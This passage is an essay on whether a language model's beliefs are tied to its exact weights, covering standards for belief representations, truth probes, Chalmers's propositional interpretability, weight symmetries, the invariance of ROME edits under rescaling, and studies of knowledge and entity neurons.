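A model that outputs "Rome" when asked where the tower is but fails most two-hop questions has only part of what we expect from a belief. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four standards for an internal representation of truth, by which they mean a way for the model to mark a sentence as true or false while processing it.

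- Accuracy: the marks are mostly right on topics where the model should know the answer.
- Coherence: they respect logic and don't depend on wording. If "Paris is in France" counts as true, "Paris is not in France" should count as false.
- Uniformity: the model marks truth in the same way for cities, numbers and other subjects.
- Use: the model relies on the marks in deciding what to output.

A representation can meet each standard more or less fully, and no standard is enough alone. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein examined a probe, a small program trained to read truth from a model's activations. It was over 80% accurate on common facts, but accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% when they added sentences containing "not". The probe had learned to detect something that only correlated with truth in the original sentences.

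One hypothetical test of whether a model uses a representation is to ask it what to take out in the rain: an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If an experimenter changes the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" from true to false and the model then recommends the newspaper, it was relying on that activation.

These standards don't require each fact to have its own weights. A single direction in the activations could mark thousands of sentences as true, regardless of which weights supplied the facts. The standards also leave open how stable a belief must be over time. ROME's edits do well on direct questions and paraphrases, but the one-way edits and two-hop failures suggest that the new information is less well connected than the model's ordinary knowledge.

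Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, likewise places standing beliefs in a network's weights and occurrent thoughts in its activations. He wants researchers to build a "thought logging" system that lists a model's beliefs, goals and other attitudes as they change. Causal tracing doesn't do this, because it tests one fact at a time, which someone has to choose in advance. He also thinks the method reveals something too fragile to be the full belief, partly because edits work in only one direction.

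His paper also gives two reasons to doubt that each belief is its own set of weights. First, anyone who believes a claim P arguably also believes "P or Q" for every other claim Q. That makes infinitely many beliefs, but a finite file contains only finitely many sets of weights. A defender could reply that only the facts a model stores directly need their own weights, and the rest follow from them.

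Second, many philosophers hold that what a belief is about depends partly on the believer's surroundings. In Putnam's example, a distant planet has a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition. People there who say "water" mean that liquid. If the same applies to language models, two identical files, one trained here and one there, could have different beliefs. The exact weights would then not fully determine what a model believes. Chalmers responds that beliefs also have a narrower content that depends only on what is inside the system, which may be all that researchers need.

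### Which statements survive a symmetry

Suppose a researcher reports that unit 17 stores a fact, and an engineer then applies a weight symmetry to a copy of the model. Some statements about the original are also true of the copy. Others are true of the copy once we apply the same symmetry to the statement. Still others depend on an arbitrary choice of order, scale or axes.

| Statement about | What a symmetry does to it | Example |
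|---|---|---|
| A unit's index | Changes in step | After reordering, what was true of unit 17 is true of unit 203 |
| A weight's size | Meaningless without a choice of scale | Rescaling turns 2 into 20 |
| A direction in the residual stream | Changes in step | Rotating the stream rotates the direction that encodes "Paris" |
| The query-key product QKᵀ | Unchanged by a change of coordinates inside a head | A and A⁻¹ cancel (rotating the stream changes the product in step) |
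| The effect of removing a hidden unit or head | Unchanged | The component contributes the same amount in every copy |

Rotary position encoding replaces QKᵀ with a separate product for each distance between tokens. *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (2026) compares such quantities to observables in physics and uses them to study what heads do without running the model on any text. Ranking heads by gradient size is less reliable because, as Kim points out, rescaling can change the ranking.

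A direction among a head's keys needs more care than a direction in the residual stream. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) notes that one symmetry can transform the keys without changing the stream. For example, the keys (3, 1) and (1, 3) have a cosine similarity of 0.6, which measures how closely their directions agree. Dividing the first coordinate of every key by 10 and multiplying that of every query by 10 leaves the scores unchanged but raises the similarity to about 0.97. Some software saves memory by discarding stored tokens according to this similarity, so two copies of a model that differ only by this rescaling could discard different tokens and then give different answers.

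Researchers often remove a unit by setting its activation to zero, which has the same effect in all copies of a ReLU network. But with the S-shaped logistic rule, a symmetry can turn an activation of 0.21 into 0.79, so setting the copy's unit to zero has the same effect as setting the original's to 1. Replacing the activation with its average has the same effect in all copies of either network.

None of these symmetries moves a hidden unit or a head to another layer. The claim that a fact depends on layer 17 can therefore be true of every copy, unlike the claim that it depends on a weight of 2.4. A hidden symmetry could still change how the computation is split between two layers.

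### Whether a ROME edit respects rescaling

Gradient descent updates rescaled copies of a network differently, and we can check whether ROME does too. Let M be a rescaling or reordering of the hidden units, so that every key *k* becomes M*k* and W becomes WM⁻¹.

1. The ordinary keys change too, so C becomes MCMᵀ.
2. C⁻¹*k*\* therefore becomes (Mᵀ)⁻¹C⁻¹*k*\*.
3. Its product with the new key M*k*\* is the same as before, because M and M⁻¹ cancel. The layer's output W*k*\* is also the same, and so is the target *v*\*, since neither depends on how the hidden units are scaled. So Λ doesn't change.
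4. The edited copy has the matrix WM⁻¹ + Λ(C⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀM⁻¹, which equals W′M⁻¹.

This is the matrix we get by editing the original first and rescaling it afterwards. In the small example, multiplying the first unit's activations by 10 gives weights of (0.3, −1), a key of (10, 1), and 400 and 1 on the diagonal of C. ROME then adds (0.1, 4) to the weights, which gives (0.4, 3). This is (4, 3) rescaled, so the edited networks still compute the same function. A gradient step of size 0.1 on the outgoing weights, with half the squared error as the loss, would raise the output from 2 to 3 in the original and from 2 to 52.5 in the copy.

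The exact match depends on the matrix C, which measures each unit's activation against that unit's usual scale. Adding the same small constant to every diagonal entry of C, a common way to make a matrix easier to invert, would break the match, but Meng and colleagues' derivation has no such constant. The result for rescaling matters more for Llama-style models than for GPT-2, whose hidden units can't be rescaled.

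The formula still works after the residual stream is rotated, if *v*\* rotates with it. But ROME searches for *v*\* with Adam, whose steps don't rotate in the same way, so the search may settle on a slightly different target in the rotated copy.

A defender of the exact-weights view can cite gradient descent as a reason to count rescaled copies of a network as different, but can't cite the ROME formula. The formula uses the activations the subject produces and the output they should lead to, and rescaling a unit changes neither the subject's role nor the output.

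### Single units, and the same fact in different models

*Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) searched seven language models for individual hidden units that respond to one person, place or thing, however the prompt mentions it. In Qwen2.5-7B, suppressing one such unit stopped the model from recalling facts about that unit's entity but left its recall of other facts intact. For most entities, activating a single unit was enough to make the model produce correct information about the entity, even when the prompt didn't mention it.

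This is good evidence that one unit can matter a great deal, but a unit for France is not a belief about Paris. If suppressing it also removes the model's information about France's currency and language, the unit controls access to many beliefs at once, whereas Henry lost only his belief about where his car keys were.

Other results make single units harder to interpret. *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons* (2023) reports that different units in one model can store the same fact, so removing one of them may have no visible effect. *Darkness Visible* (2026) questions whether some units that earlier work called "knowledge neurons" store facts. For each of 20 prompts, it selected the 20 units in one layer that seemed to contribute most to the answer. On average, 7.3 of the 20 belonged to the same group of 27 units, compared with about 0.2 expected by chance. Switching off the selected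 units raised the probability of the right answer by 8 percentage points. The paper concludes that these units direct information instead of storing it, but 20 prompts are too few to establish this for language models in general.

If a fact depends on particular weights, as the exact-weights view suggests, it also matters whether separate training runs put that fact in comparable places. No published study appears to have located the same fact in language models that differ only in their random seed. The closest is *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, which examined seven models. Their entity units were mostly in early layers, but the effects of changing those units varied between model families, which also differ in design and training data.

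Researchers could run the missing experiment on the PolyPythias collection, which provides models of the same size trained with different seeds. They could trace one fact in each model and then edit it at several layers. If Hase and colleagues are right, tracing might point to different layers in different models, while editing one fixed layer might work in nearly all of them.
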